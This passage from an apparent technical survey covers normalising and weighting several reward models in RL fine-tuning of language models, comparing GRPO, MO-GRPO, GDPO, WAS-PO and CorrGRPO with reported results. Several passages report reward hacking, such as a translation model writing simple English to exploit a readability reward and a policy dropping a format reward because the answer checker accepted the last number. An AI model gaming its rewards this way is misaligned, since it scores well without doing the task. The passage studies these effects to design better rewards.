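| Raw score | z-score | Min-max | Minus the median | Rank | Sigmoid of score minus median |
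|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.78 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −0.59 | 0.07 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 13 | 1.96 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1.00 |

The z-score is the usual choice:

$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = \frac{r_k(x,y) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Xu and colleagues standardize each reward with a mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ that stay fixed throughout RL. They compute both before RL starts, by scoring many answers that their supervised fine-tuned model writes to validation prompts. They then clip the standardized rewards, for example at −5 and 5. This method assumes that the standard deviation summarizes the spread fairly and that the starting model's answers resemble those the policy will write later.

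A single outlier can break the first assumption. In the table, it reduces the z-score gap between the answers scoring 0 and 1 from 0.89 to 0.20. Clipping the z-scores doesn't fix this, because the outlier has already inflated σ. A developer can instead remove extreme scores before computing σ, or replace σ with the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

The second assumption holds less well as training improves the policy. If most of its answers score more than five reference standard deviations above the reference mean, clipping gives them all a reward of 5, even when their original scores differ.

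A subtler mistake is to compute σ over all prompts at once. The pooled variance is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompt averages, and only the first part affects the policy. For example, two rewards might both have a standard deviation of 0.5 within prompts. The first has the same average on every prompt, while the second has prompt averages with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because some prompts are harder or because the Bradley–Terry loss left their offsets arbitrary. The pooled standard deviations are then 0.5 and 2.06. Dividing by them gives standard deviations within prompts of 1 and 0.24, so normalisation makes the first reward about four times as strong as the second, although they were equally strong before.

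An identity given by Razin and colleagues suggests a remedy. The variance of a reward on a prompt equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers. To estimate the average of this variance over prompts, a developer can sample two answers to each prompt, square the difference between their scores, average over prompts, and halve the result. Both answers to a prompt share the same offset, so subtracting their scores removes it from the estimate.

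The answers used to measure each reward's spread also matter. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) standardised each reward over the existing responses in a training dataset. That suited their method, which fine-tuned a model on those responses with the scores written into the prompt. In RL, however, the reward models score the policy's own answers, and Razin and colleagues' result means that a reward's spread on those answers may be quite different from its spread on answers from another source.

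Reward statistics also depend on the choice of prompts. Ichihara and colleagues found that they differ between kinds of text. When a small Llama model translated English into Japanese, a readability score averaged 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts, and they suggest that such shifts could make training with fixed statistics unstable. In a plain sum, the shift in the average should be harmless because only the spread matters, and the spread varied less, from 0.16 on speech to 0.23 on social media. *ReCal* (2026), which trains a model to route queries between language models, computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each dataset so that no data source dominates, though it applies them to advantages rather than raw rewards. The drawback is that a dataset on which all the answers are about equally good gets as much influence as one with real differences.

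Min-max scaling maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = \frac{r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}$$

It works best when the limits are known in advance, as with a rubric marked out of ten. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), a method for choosing which prompts to train on, recommends it for rewards with known bounds. Bradley–Terry scores have no such bounds, so the developer has to use the highest and lowest scores in a sample. These depend on two unusual answers and tend to move apart as the sample grows. In the table, one outlier squeezes the other four answers into the bottom fifth of the range.

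Rewards with equal ranges can still have unequal effective weights. A pass-or-fail check that half the answers pass has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. A reward model whose scores mostly cluster near the middle may have a standard deviation of 0.1. At equal stated weights, the check would then have five times the effective weight of the reward model.

Centring subtracts a prompt-specific reference score, r_ref(x), without changing the scale. It is useful before applying a curve or a clip. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from the supervised model to estimate the 85th percentile of the scores. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that", since a reply at least as safe as a refusal is safe enough. The percentile is a guess at the score of a good answer that the model can still reach. Their log-sigmoid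 curve, which a later section covers, flattens above the reference score, so a reference that is too low gives the policy little extra reward for improving.

Passing centred scores through a sigmoid bounds them between 0 and 1 but doesn't make them comparable. If the two example rewards are normally distributed around their reference scores, the sigmoid reduces the ratio of their standard deviations from 8 to about 3.4. The reward with the wider spread also saturates, because many of its scores end up near 0 or 1, where further improvement or decline barely changes them.

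Another method is to replace scores with ranks. A developer scores a set of reference answers to the same prompt and replaces the new answer's score with the fraction of them it beats. This limits the effect of outliers, and if a reward rarely gives ties, its ranks on reference-policy answers have a standard deviation of about 0.29 whatever its original scale. But because ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores, a trivial difference in tone can count for as much as the difference between safe and dangerous advice. Once the policy's answers beat all the reference answers, they score 1 and further improvement can't raise the score. Fu and colleagues use a smoother version of this method, averaging the sigmoid of the score difference over several reference answers. They found that a single reference answer was enough for good performance.

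### Statistics that move during training

Glaese and colleagues rescaled Sparrow's two rewards using running means and standard deviations. A running mean is typically a moving average, μₜ = (1 − α)μₜ₋₁ + αmₜ, where mₜ is the average score in the latest batch and α sets how quickly the influence of older batches fades. The running variance works the same way. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) instead computes fresh z-scores in each batch for two bonus rewards, which it adds to a main reward with weights of 0 or 0.1. It leaves the main reward unnormalised, so the bonuses' share of the total still depends on how widely the main reward varies.

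Running statistics need no sampling stage before training, and they adjust as the policy changes. But this means the objective changes too. If the standard deviation of a reward falls from 4 to 1 as the answers become more alike, a one-point difference in raw score counts four times as much relative to the KL penalty and to any reward with a stable spread, even though the weights and β are unchanged. Xu and colleagues chose frozen statistics for this reason, arguing that the rapid changes early in training make the targets shift and the updates oscillate.

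Dividing by a small standard deviation is the more serious hazard. Suppose 63 of the 64 answers in a batch pass a format check. The single failure gets a z-score of −7.9. In a batch of 512 with one failure, it gets −22.6, enough to outweigh every other reward on that answer. The usual safeguard of adding a tiny constant to σ (10⁻⁶ in *Rubric Curriculum RL*) prevents division by zero when all the scores are identical, but it doesn't help when they differ very slightly. Setting a minimum σ based on the reward's known noise, or clipping the z-score, would help more.

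Min-max scaling needs a separate rule for a reward that doesn't vary. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of recommendations, scales each objective within a group of sampled lists. If an objective is constant across the group, every list gets the same small positive score for it, so that the objective doesn't favor any of them. But if a group had only two lists and their scores differed slightly, scaling would still push those scores to opposite ends of the scale.

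*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) provides evidence that this amplification does harm. Removing the division by the standard deviation within GRPO groups improved both the quality and the diversity of answers when the reward was Bradley–Terry-style, with noisy scores that may be tightly clustered. The change had little effect with exact 0-or-1 rewards on mathematics problems. Dividing by the standard deviation seems safe when the spread reflects real differences in quality.

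### Runs with and without normalisation

Ichihara and colleagues tested this directly by training small models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards, accuracy (measured by BLEURT, a learned metric) and readability. The readability scores had the larger standard deviation. Training Llama-3.2-3B on the raw sum raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, because the model learned to write simple English, which scored extremely well as readable Japanese. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When the team normalised each reward separately within GRPO groups, both scores rose slightly and the win rate was 68.8%.

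They also tried fixed normalisation, using a mean and standard deviation estimated beforehand on an older translation dataset. This also prevented the exploit and performed only slightly worse than normalising within groups, so they conclude that developers need a reasonable scale but can obtain it in different ways.

The benefit of normalisation depends on whether the model can exploit one of the rewards. With Qwen2.5-7B, the raw sum improved readability without reducing accuracy. In English-to-Chinese translation, training Llama on raw rewards made 68.7% of its outputs non-Chinese, against 5.6% with normalisation. But when Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, the raw sum produced only 1.2% non-Chinese outputs, and its win rate was 71.5%, close to the normalised version's 74.0%. Much of the damage came from a loophole in one reward, and the unequal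 scales increased the reward for exploiting it.

Fu and colleagues tested several transformations on a single reward, training Gemma2-2B with PPO. Their results show that normalising the scale is no protection against reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that score well without being good. The figures are win rates against the supervised model on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, so 50% means no change:

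| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Running z-score | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one running standard deviation either side of the mean | 0% |
| Running min-max | 67.0% |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that rewards should be bounded. The failure of clipping complicates that conclusion, but the clipping limits follow the running statistics, so they can rise with the inflated scores. Min-max scaling probably also shrank the reward relative to the KL penalty. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 in the same setting also improved the win rate, so some of the benefit may have come from a stricter penalty. The experiment used only one reward, so it can't show which transformation best preserves a balance between several.

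### What to check before training

Most scale problems show up in a few hundred training prompts with several answers each from the policy that is about to be trained. Scoring those answers with every reward model takes little time compared with an RL run, and lets a developer check the following:

- The standard deviation of each reward within prompts, multiplied by its intended weight. If these effective weights don't match the developer's priorities, the weights or the scales need to change.
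- The correlation of each reward with the weighted total, again within prompts. A negative value means that training will probably lower that reward at first.
- The shape of each distribution. A long tail argues against min-max scaling, and a pile of scores at a clipping limit means that the reward has already saturated.
- How often a reward gives every answer to a prompt nearly the same score. A harmlessness model may have nothing to say about recipes, and normalising its scores on those prompts would turn noise into a training signal. A second reward model trained with a different random seed can help here: if the two disagree about which answer is better, the differences are probably noise.
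- The same figures for each main type of prompt, because one pooled number can hide a reward that dominates on code and disappears in conversation.

The developer then has to set β for the rescaled total and store the statistics with the reward model's version number, since retraining either the reward model or the starting policy outdates the statistics. It also helps to log the raw scores during the run, because z-scores recomputed in every batch always average zero and can't show whether the policy is improving.

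## Should rewards be normalised before or after they are added?

Developers who use GRPO with several rewards normally add them first, so the algorithm normalises only the weighted totals within each group of answers. Since September 2025, several research teams have proposed normalising each reward within the group before adding them. The switch takes only a few lines of code, but it changes what the weights mean, because they then apply to normalised rewards.

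### What adding first hides

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, illustrates a problem with adding rewards before normalising them. Suppose a prompt has two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If the first answer scores 0 on both and the second scores 1 on only one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.7071 (using the sample formula, which divides by one less than the number of answers), so the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the second answer instead scores 1 on both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation also doubles, so the advantages are unchanged and the second answer gets no extra credit for the second reward.

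Normalising each reward before adding them preserves the difference between earning one reward and earning both. Each reward contributes ±0.7071 if the two answers differ on it and nothing if they tie. The advantages are therefore ±0.7071 when the second answer earns one reward and ±1.4142 when it earns both.

Liu and colleagues measure the lost information by counting how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and separate normalisation produces many more. That count combines two effects. First, dividing by the standard deviation removes information about the size of the gap between answers. Dropping the division keeps the size of the gap, giving ±0.5 and ±1 in the example. Second, GRPO gives the same advantage to any two answers in a group with the same weighted total, however they earned it. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains image-captioning models, proves this and treats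 the discarded information as a defect. But a weighted sum is supposed to treat such answers alike, because equal weights mean that a point of either reward is worth the same.

The extra distinctions can be arbitrary. Suppose one of four answers passes only check 1, two pass only check 2, and the last fails both. GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of 0.5. Separate normalisation gives 0.63 to the answer that passed check 1 and 0.37 to each of the two that passed check 2, only because fewer answers in this group passed check 1.

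Normalising rewards separately can also produce ties. Liu and colleagues describe three answers that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, and write that their method gives these answers non-zero advantages. However, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so at equal weights they cancel and the three answers tie.

### MO-GRPO and GDPO

The translation experiments of Ichihara and colleagues, described in the previous section, used a method they call MO-GRPO (Multi-Objective GRPO), published in September 2025. GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) followed in January 2026. In the table, r is the score of answer j on reward k, and m and s are a mean and a standard deviation over the group, unless marked "batch":

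| Step | GRPO on the sum | MO-GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sample a group of answers and score each on every reward | Same | Same |
| 2 | Add: $R_j = \sum_k w_k r_{k,j}$ | Normalise each reward: $a_{k,j} = (r_{k,j} - m_k)/s_k$ | Normalise each reward: $a_{k,j} = (r_{k,j} - m_k)/s_k$ |
| 3 | Normalise the total: $A_j = (R_j - m_R)/s_R$ | Add with equal weights: $A_j = \sum_k a_{k,j}$ | Add with weights: $S_j = \sum_k w_k a_{k,j}$ |
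| 4 | None | None | Normalise over the batch: $A_j = (S_j - m_S^{\text{batch}})/(s_S^{\text{batch}} + \epsilon)$ |

GDPO's last step stops the advantages from growing as a developer adds rewards. Every group's normalised scores already average zero, so the step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. It still seems to matter, because some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without it.

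Ichihara and colleagues prove that with K uncorrelated rewards and large groups, MO-GRPO's advantage has a correlation of 1/√K with every reward, which is 0.71 for two rewards. In the previous section's example, adding raw scores with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5 gave correlations of 0.99 and 0.12. They also show that multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves MO-GRPO's ranking of the answers unchanged. Weights therefore have to be applied after normalisation, as in GDPO, because a weight multiplied into the raw scores would cancel out.

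The simplest test of MO-GRPO was a choice among 50 options with three noisy rewards, where the noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. This setting suits separate normalisation unusually well, because the reward with the widest spread was simply the noisiest.

Ichihara and colleagues' instruction-following results are harder to interpret. One reward came from a model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other was higher for answers close to a reference length. Training a small Llama model on the raw sum raised the first reward from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.37. Training with MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. The researchers consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards, though a developer could equally conclude that the training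 had achieved nothing.

Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, proposed the same normalise-then-add step for models that take images as well as text. Their reason was that a format reward is learned early and then dominates the total. This is less of a problem for GRPO than it sounds, because subtracting the group mean removes any reward that all the answers share. (A later section covers weights that change as rewards are learned at different speeds.)

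### How GDPO compares with GRPO

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call software tools. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the output, and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 compared the tool names, parameter names and parameter values with a reference. Training used 4,000 examples and ran for 100 steps, with four answers per question. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs and tested on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, were:

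| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

With the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead was smaller: 40.87% against 39.20% for accuracy, and 82.23% against 81.64% for format.

The 0% result shows that dropping the standard deviation doesn't always work, even though it restores the size of the gaps. The likely cause is that the correctness reward spans six points and the format reward only one. When a group's answers tie on correctness, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales their format differences up to a standard deviation of one. Without the division, those differences stay small compared with the correctness gaps on other prompts.

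Scale also complicates the comparison between GRPO and GDPO. GDPO both puts the two rewards on the same scale and preserves more distinctions, and either change could explain its better results. Running GRPO on rewards rescaled by fixed constants would help separate the two effects.

The mathematics experiments are cleaner in this respect, because both rewards were 0 or 1: one for a correct answer, and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 answers per problem. The table gives accuracy as GRPO / GDPO, in per cent:

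| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 23.1 / 29.4 | 50.2 / 53.1 | 54.6 / 56.9 |
| MATH | 83.6 / 86.2 | 94.1 / 93.9 | 93.9 / 93.9 |
| AMC | 64.5 / 69.0 | 83.8 / 84.0 | 85.2 / 84.3 |
| Minerva | 43.5 / 44.0 | 53.2 / 53.8 | 52.4 / 51.9 |
| Olympiad Bench | 44.3 / 46.6 | 60.2 / 59.7 | 66.8 / 67.5 |

GDPO gave higher accuracy than GRPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons, and GRPO did as well or better in the other five. Most of GDPO's large gains were on the smallest model, where GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps. On AIME, the hardest test, the length limit left every model less accurate than before training under both methods.

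GDPO's advantage on length was much more consistent. Its models exceeded the limit less often in all fifteen comparisons. For the 7B model on AIME, for example, the rates were 0.2% with GDPO and 2.1% without it. The normalisation probably explains part of this. If one answer in a group of 16 is too long, its normalised length score is −3.75. If half the answers are wrong, a wrong answer's normalised correctness score is only −0.97. GDPO therefore penalises a rare overlong answer almost four times as heavily as a common mistake, while the raw sum deducts one point for each.

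On programming problems with two rewards, GDPO raised the pass rate on all four benchmarks by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly the same, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and broke the length limit less often. The next section discusses Liu and colleagues' experiments with varying the weights and making one reward conditional on another.

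Other teams have found smaller differences. *CorrGRPO* used GDPO as a baseline when training four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on seven rewards. GDPO's average pass rate across four benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the 7B model. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of annotated training logs, none of four GDPO variants beat a single reward that made the auxiliary rewards conditional on correctness. *What Broke & Why* attributes the failure of the plain five-reward version to a diluted correctness signal. That is plausible, because correctness accounts for only a fifth of the variance of the sum when five uncorrelated rewards have equal weights. Another of the four runs ran out of memory, which weakens the logs as evidence about the method.

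### Separate normalisation pursues a different objective

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, worked out what GDPO optimises. Dividing reward k by its standard deviation on prompt x, σₖ(x), is the same as dividing its weight by that number. If the normalisation statistics are treated as constants and there is no KL penalty, GDPO's average update therefore raises

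$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]\right]$$

GDPO divides each reward by a number that depends on the prompt, so the ratio between the rewards' effective weights varies from prompt to prompt. GRPO divides the weighted sum by a number that depends on the prompt, which changes how much each prompt counts but not the ratio between the weights.

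For example, suppose two rewards have equal weights. On prompt A, both have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a point of either reward counts the same under GDPO. On prompt B, the first reward's standard deviation is still 0.5 but the second's is 0.125, so one point of the second counts as much as four points of the first.

Separate normalisation can leave a policy short of the Pareto front for average raw rewards, even if training succeeds perfectly. At GDPO's optimum, lowering r₂ slightly on prompt B would raise r₁ there by four times as much. Raising r₂ by the same amount on prompt A would lower r₁ there by only that amount. Together, these changes would leave average r₂ the same and raise average r₁. A policy trained with the same relative weights on r₁ and r₂ for every prompt would already have made both changes.

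The size of the effect depends on the rewards. Olaleye and colleagues note that for 0-or-1 rewards in groups of four, the standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58 whenever it isn't zero, so the ratio changes little. In groups of 16, the nonzero standard deviation ranges from 0.25 to 0.52. Continuous scores have no such lower limit, so a reward that hardly varies on a prompt can get a very large weight there.

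Dividing a reward by its standard deviation amplifies small variation, which is a problem when that variation is noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves, for a single reward, that this division raises the minimum error of the estimated gradient in proportion to one over the variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the minimum if nothing else changes. Normalising rewards separately exposes each of them to this risk. Olaleye and colleagues used a length reward that ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76 among answers that passed a basic accuracy check. If all four answers in a group passed, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, stretched those trivial differences to the same spread as a real difference in accuracy.

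*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GDPO has a related weakness, often concentrating most of the advantage on a few answers when rewards are skewed or tied. To address this, the paper replaces z-scores with a form of ranking that keeps some information about the size of the gaps between rewards.

### Correlated rewards count more than once

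Neither order of operations deals with rewards that overlap. Let S be the weighted sum of normalised rewards and ρ the correlation between two of them. Olaleye and colleagues give the covariance between S and reward k as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S, a_k) = w_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\, \rho_{jk}$$

Suppose a developer normalises rewards for helpfulness, completeness and safety to unit variance, then adds them with a weight of one each. If helpfulness and completeness have a correlation of 0.9 and safety is uncorrelated with both, their covariances with the sum are 1.9, 1.9 and 1 respectively. Helpfulness and completeness together account for 79% of the variance of the sum, compared with 67% if all three were uncorrelated, because whatever makes an answer both helpful and complete is counted twice.

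Whether this is a mistake depends on what the rewards measure. If helpfulness and completeness are separate goods that happen to occur together, an answer with both deserves credit for both. If they are two imperfect measurements of one quality, the developer has accidentally doubled that quality's weight.

Olaleye and colleagues designed WAS-PO to count the shared part of correlated rewards only once. The method normalises each reward over the whole batch, estimates the correlation matrix Σ, and multiplies the normalised rewards by Σ^(−1/2). This step, called whitening, turns the rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards. The method then adds the components using the chosen weights.

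The trouble appears when the result is translated back into weights on the original rewards. For two rewards with weights a and b, where a is the larger, and correlation ρ, the weight on the second becomes

$$v_2 = 0.5\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}} - \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

As ρ approaches one, the second fraction grows without limit, so v₂ eventually turns negative. Setting the two fractions equal and solving for ρ gives the threshold:

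$$\rho^* = \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

When the correlation between two rewards exceeds a threshold, whitening them before adding them causes training to lower the reward with the smaller weight. The threshold is 0.8 for weights of 1 and 0.5, and 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. This reversal never happens when the weights are equal or the correlation is negative. It happens because whitening separates correlated rewards by subtracting some of each from the other. Above the threshold, whitening subtracts more of the lower-weighted reward than its own weight adds.

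Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics with weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format. They gave the format reward only for correct answers. Early in training, the correlation between the two rewards was about 0.98, which makes the whitened weights 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format. The format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy kept rising. The model could abandon the format without losing accuracy reward because the answer extractor would accept the last number in the text. WAS-PO also averages its correlation estimate over many steps, so the reversal persisted after the actual correlation had dropped.

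If the reward with the smaller weight measured safety, whitening could train a model to be less safe even though both weights were positive and both reward models were accurate. Olaleye and colleagues advise against whitening a safety reward unless its final weight is kept at zero or above.

Xu and colleagues use a gentler correction in their medical system. They multiply each reward's weight by 1/(1 + c), where c is the sum of its absolute correlations with the other rewards. If two rewards have a correlation of 0.9, each keeps 53% of its weight, so the pair counts about as much as one reward. The correction can't make a weight negative. But because it uses absolute values, it also reduces the weights of two rewards that strongly conflict, even though neither duplicates the other.

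### Higher training reward, no better accuracy

WAS-PO's main experiments were on tool calling, again with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The two-reward version used accuracy and format, the three-reward version added length, and the four-reward version added structure. The training figures are the weighted reward averaged over 500 steps. Held-out accuracy is the score on 500 prompts the model had not trained on.

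| Rewards | Training reward: GRPO / GDPO / WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy: GRPO / GDPO / WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 / 0.985 / 0.970 | 0.479 / 0.474 / 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.013 / 1.089 / 1.130 | 0.397 / 0.446 / 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.116 / 1.257 / 1.306 | 0.519 / 0.516 / 0.486 |

With three and four rewards, WAS-PO had a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, but its held-out accuracy was no better. With four rewards, its accuracy was three points lower than GDPO's, although only two runs per method had held-out scores. GRPO had the lowest training reward in the four-reward runs and the highest held-out accuracy.

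The design of the rewards explains much of this. Every secondary reward was zero unless the accuracy score was above zero, so a slightly accurate answer could receive most of them. With four rewards, about two-thirds of WAS-PO's training gain came from the secondary rewards. The share of answers scoring above zero for accuracy rose from 83% to 87%, while average accuracy rose by only 0.014. The held-out prompts left little room for such gains. In the three-reward runs, models trained with either method already used the right format there 99% of the time.

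Another difference is that training rewards came from randomly sampled answers, while the held-out test used the model's most likely token at each step. A method that makes the policy less random sooner can therefore raise training rewards without improving held-out results. Olaleye and colleagues do not establish how much each explanation contributes.

It is also unclear whether whitening caused the training gains, because WAS-PO also normalises over the batch, whereas GDPO normalises within each prompt's group. In three runs with two rewards, the batch version scored 0.965 without whitening and 0.972 with it, while GDPO scored 0.986. This suggests that whitening did not cause WAS-PO's lower score in that setting. The team did not test the batch version without whitening on three or four rewards.

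### Keeping the sum and changing the divisor

*CorrGRPO* (September 2026) leaves the weighted total alone and changes only what GRPO divides it by:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - m_R}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}} + \epsilon}$$

The double sum runs over all pairs of rewards, including each reward with itself, but omits rewards that don't vary within the group. The divisor is √K when the rewards are uncorrelated and K when they are perfectly correlated, so duplicating a reward doesn't double the advantage.

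Normalising the rewards after adding them only multiplies GRPO's advantages within a group by a positive number. This changes how much each prompt counts in training, but not which answers training favours or how the rewards trade off against each other. A reward with a large scale can still dominate the total.

In the two-answer example from the start of this section, CorrGRPO gives ±0.5 whether the better answer earns one reward or both. Liu and colleagues treat agreement between rewards as a reason for a larger update, while CorrGRPO treats it as possible repetition. Each approach suits some rewards. Passing a safety check and passing a factual check are separate achievements, but code that passes all its tests must also run, so the rewards for running and passing overlap.

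The reported results favour CorrGRPO. The average pass rates on four programming benchmarks were:

| Qwen2.5-Coder size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

Much of the 7B model's gain came from LeetCode problems like those in training, of which it solved 24.1% with CorrGRPO and 15.8% with GRPO. In tool calling, CorrGRPO beat GRPO with all three models tested. But the test set drawn from the same source as the training data had only 80 examples, so the smallest gain, 1.4 points, is about one more correct example.

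The third test used rewards for two goals that can conflict, completing a user's task and resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On Agent Security Bench, which was not used in training, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 31.4% to 47.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 57.4% to 58.6% with Qwen3-8B.

These gains are surprisingly large for a change that only rescales each prompt's update. *CorrGRPO* reports that its policies often stayed more random for longer during training, which may have helped them find better answers. If so, some of the benefit could come from smaller updates, which could be tested by comparing against GRPO with a lower learning rate. Adding the new divisor to GDPO lowered the average pass rate from 48.9% to 48.2%. That fits the mathematics, since GDPO already equalises most of the scales that the divisor is meant to correct.

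### Matching the order to the weights

The choice depends on what the developer means by a weight. If the weights mean that a point of one reward is worth a fixed number of points of another on every prompt, the rewards should be added first. The best way to handle arbitrary scales is then to divide each reward by a fixed standard deviation measured before training. This method matches the objective J most closely, and in Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiments it kept most of the benefit of separate normalisation. It is also safer for a harmlessness reward, whose importance should not depend on how much its scores happen to vary across a few sampled answers.

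Normalising rewards before adding them suits a developer who wants each reward to have a set share of influence over every update. This makes sense when a reward model's scores vary more on some prompts than on others for reasons unrelated to quality. The developer also needs to set a minimum standard deviation, or ignore near-ties, so that noise doesn't get a large weight.

A developer may instead intend the weights to apply to distinct underlying qualities, with any overlap between rewards counted once. Whitening is the most literal way to do this, but it can turn a reward's weight negative, which makes it hard to recommend on present evidence. Merging near-duplicate rewards before training, or lowering their weights by hand, removes most of the double counting without that risk.

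## How are the weights for a single model chosen?

Most developers ship one model, so they need a single weight vector once they have settled the reward scales and the order of normalisation. They can choose the weights by judgement, train models with several candidate weightings and compare them, or fit the weights to people's overall preferences or to a written policy.

### Setting weights by hand

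Usually a developer ranks the qualities by importance, sets weights to match, trains a model, reads its answers and adjusts the weights. Choosing the first weights takes no compute, but every adjustment requires another RL run. No formal criterion guides the choice, so the weights depend on the judgement of whoever reads the answers.

Published reward mixes come mostly from reasoning models and specialised systems. Mistral disclosed the mix for its first reasoning model in *Magistral* (2025), and Microsoft did the same in the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025). *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) gives the weights for a model that diagnoses what went wrong when an AI agent behaved unsafely. All three also have a rule that overrides the weights:

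| Source | Weights | Overriding rule |
|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | Correctness 0.9, format 0.1, consistent language 0.1, length penalty of up to 0.1 | An answer in the wrong format scores 0 and gets no further grading |
| *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* | Accuracy adjusted for length 8/13, repetition penalty 1/13 | A missing end marker sets the accuracy score to −0.5, and a malformed reasoning block sets it to −1 |
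| *AgentDoG 1.5* | Failure mode 0.3, real-world harm 0.4, source of risk 0.3 | All three scores are 0 if the answer contains no real analysis |

Among answers in the right format, Mistral's numbers always rank correct ones above wrong ones. The worst correct answer, which is too long and in mixed languages, scores 0.9, while the best wrong one scores 0.2. *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small models to reason with tools, sets a similar order by halving each successive weight: 2 for the outcome, 1 for tool use, 0.5 for the process and 0.25 for an alignment term. Each weight exceeds the sum of the smaller ones, so if every score is 0 or 1, success on one term outweighs success on all the lower-weighted terms combined.

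Mistral used a small language reward and translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. The trained model rarely mixed languages and kept its reasoning performance. If half the answers to a problem are correct and 90% keep to one language, the effective weights are 0.45 for correctness and 0.03 for language, a ratio of 15 to 1. A quality that a model learns easily seems to need very little weight.

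Weights can also reflect how much a developer trusts a measurement. *HomeGuard* (2026), a safeguard that looks for hazards in household tasks, gives a low weight to a text-similarity score because it is noisy. It gives a weight of 2 to an unambiguous check of the hazard category, partly to compensate. Other developers mainly want to keep any single reward from dominating. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), for example, sets its four weights to "comparable scales" for this reason.

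### Searching over a few candidates

A small search replaces some of this guesswork. The developer trains one policy for each of several weight vectors, asks people or an AI judge to compare the policies' answers to held-out prompts, and keeps the weights whose policy they prefer. The chosen weights therefore reflect the judges' preferences. The weighted total can't be used for this comparison because each policy is trained to maximise a different total.

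The number of RL runs needed to search for weights grows quickly with the number of rewards. Trying four values for each ratio between weights takes four runs with two rewards and 256 with five. Small samples of judgements are also noisy. With 200 judgements per candidate, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a search can easily pick weights that scored well by chance over better ones. Kim and colleagues note that human review and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) make each candidate expensive to inspect as well as to train.

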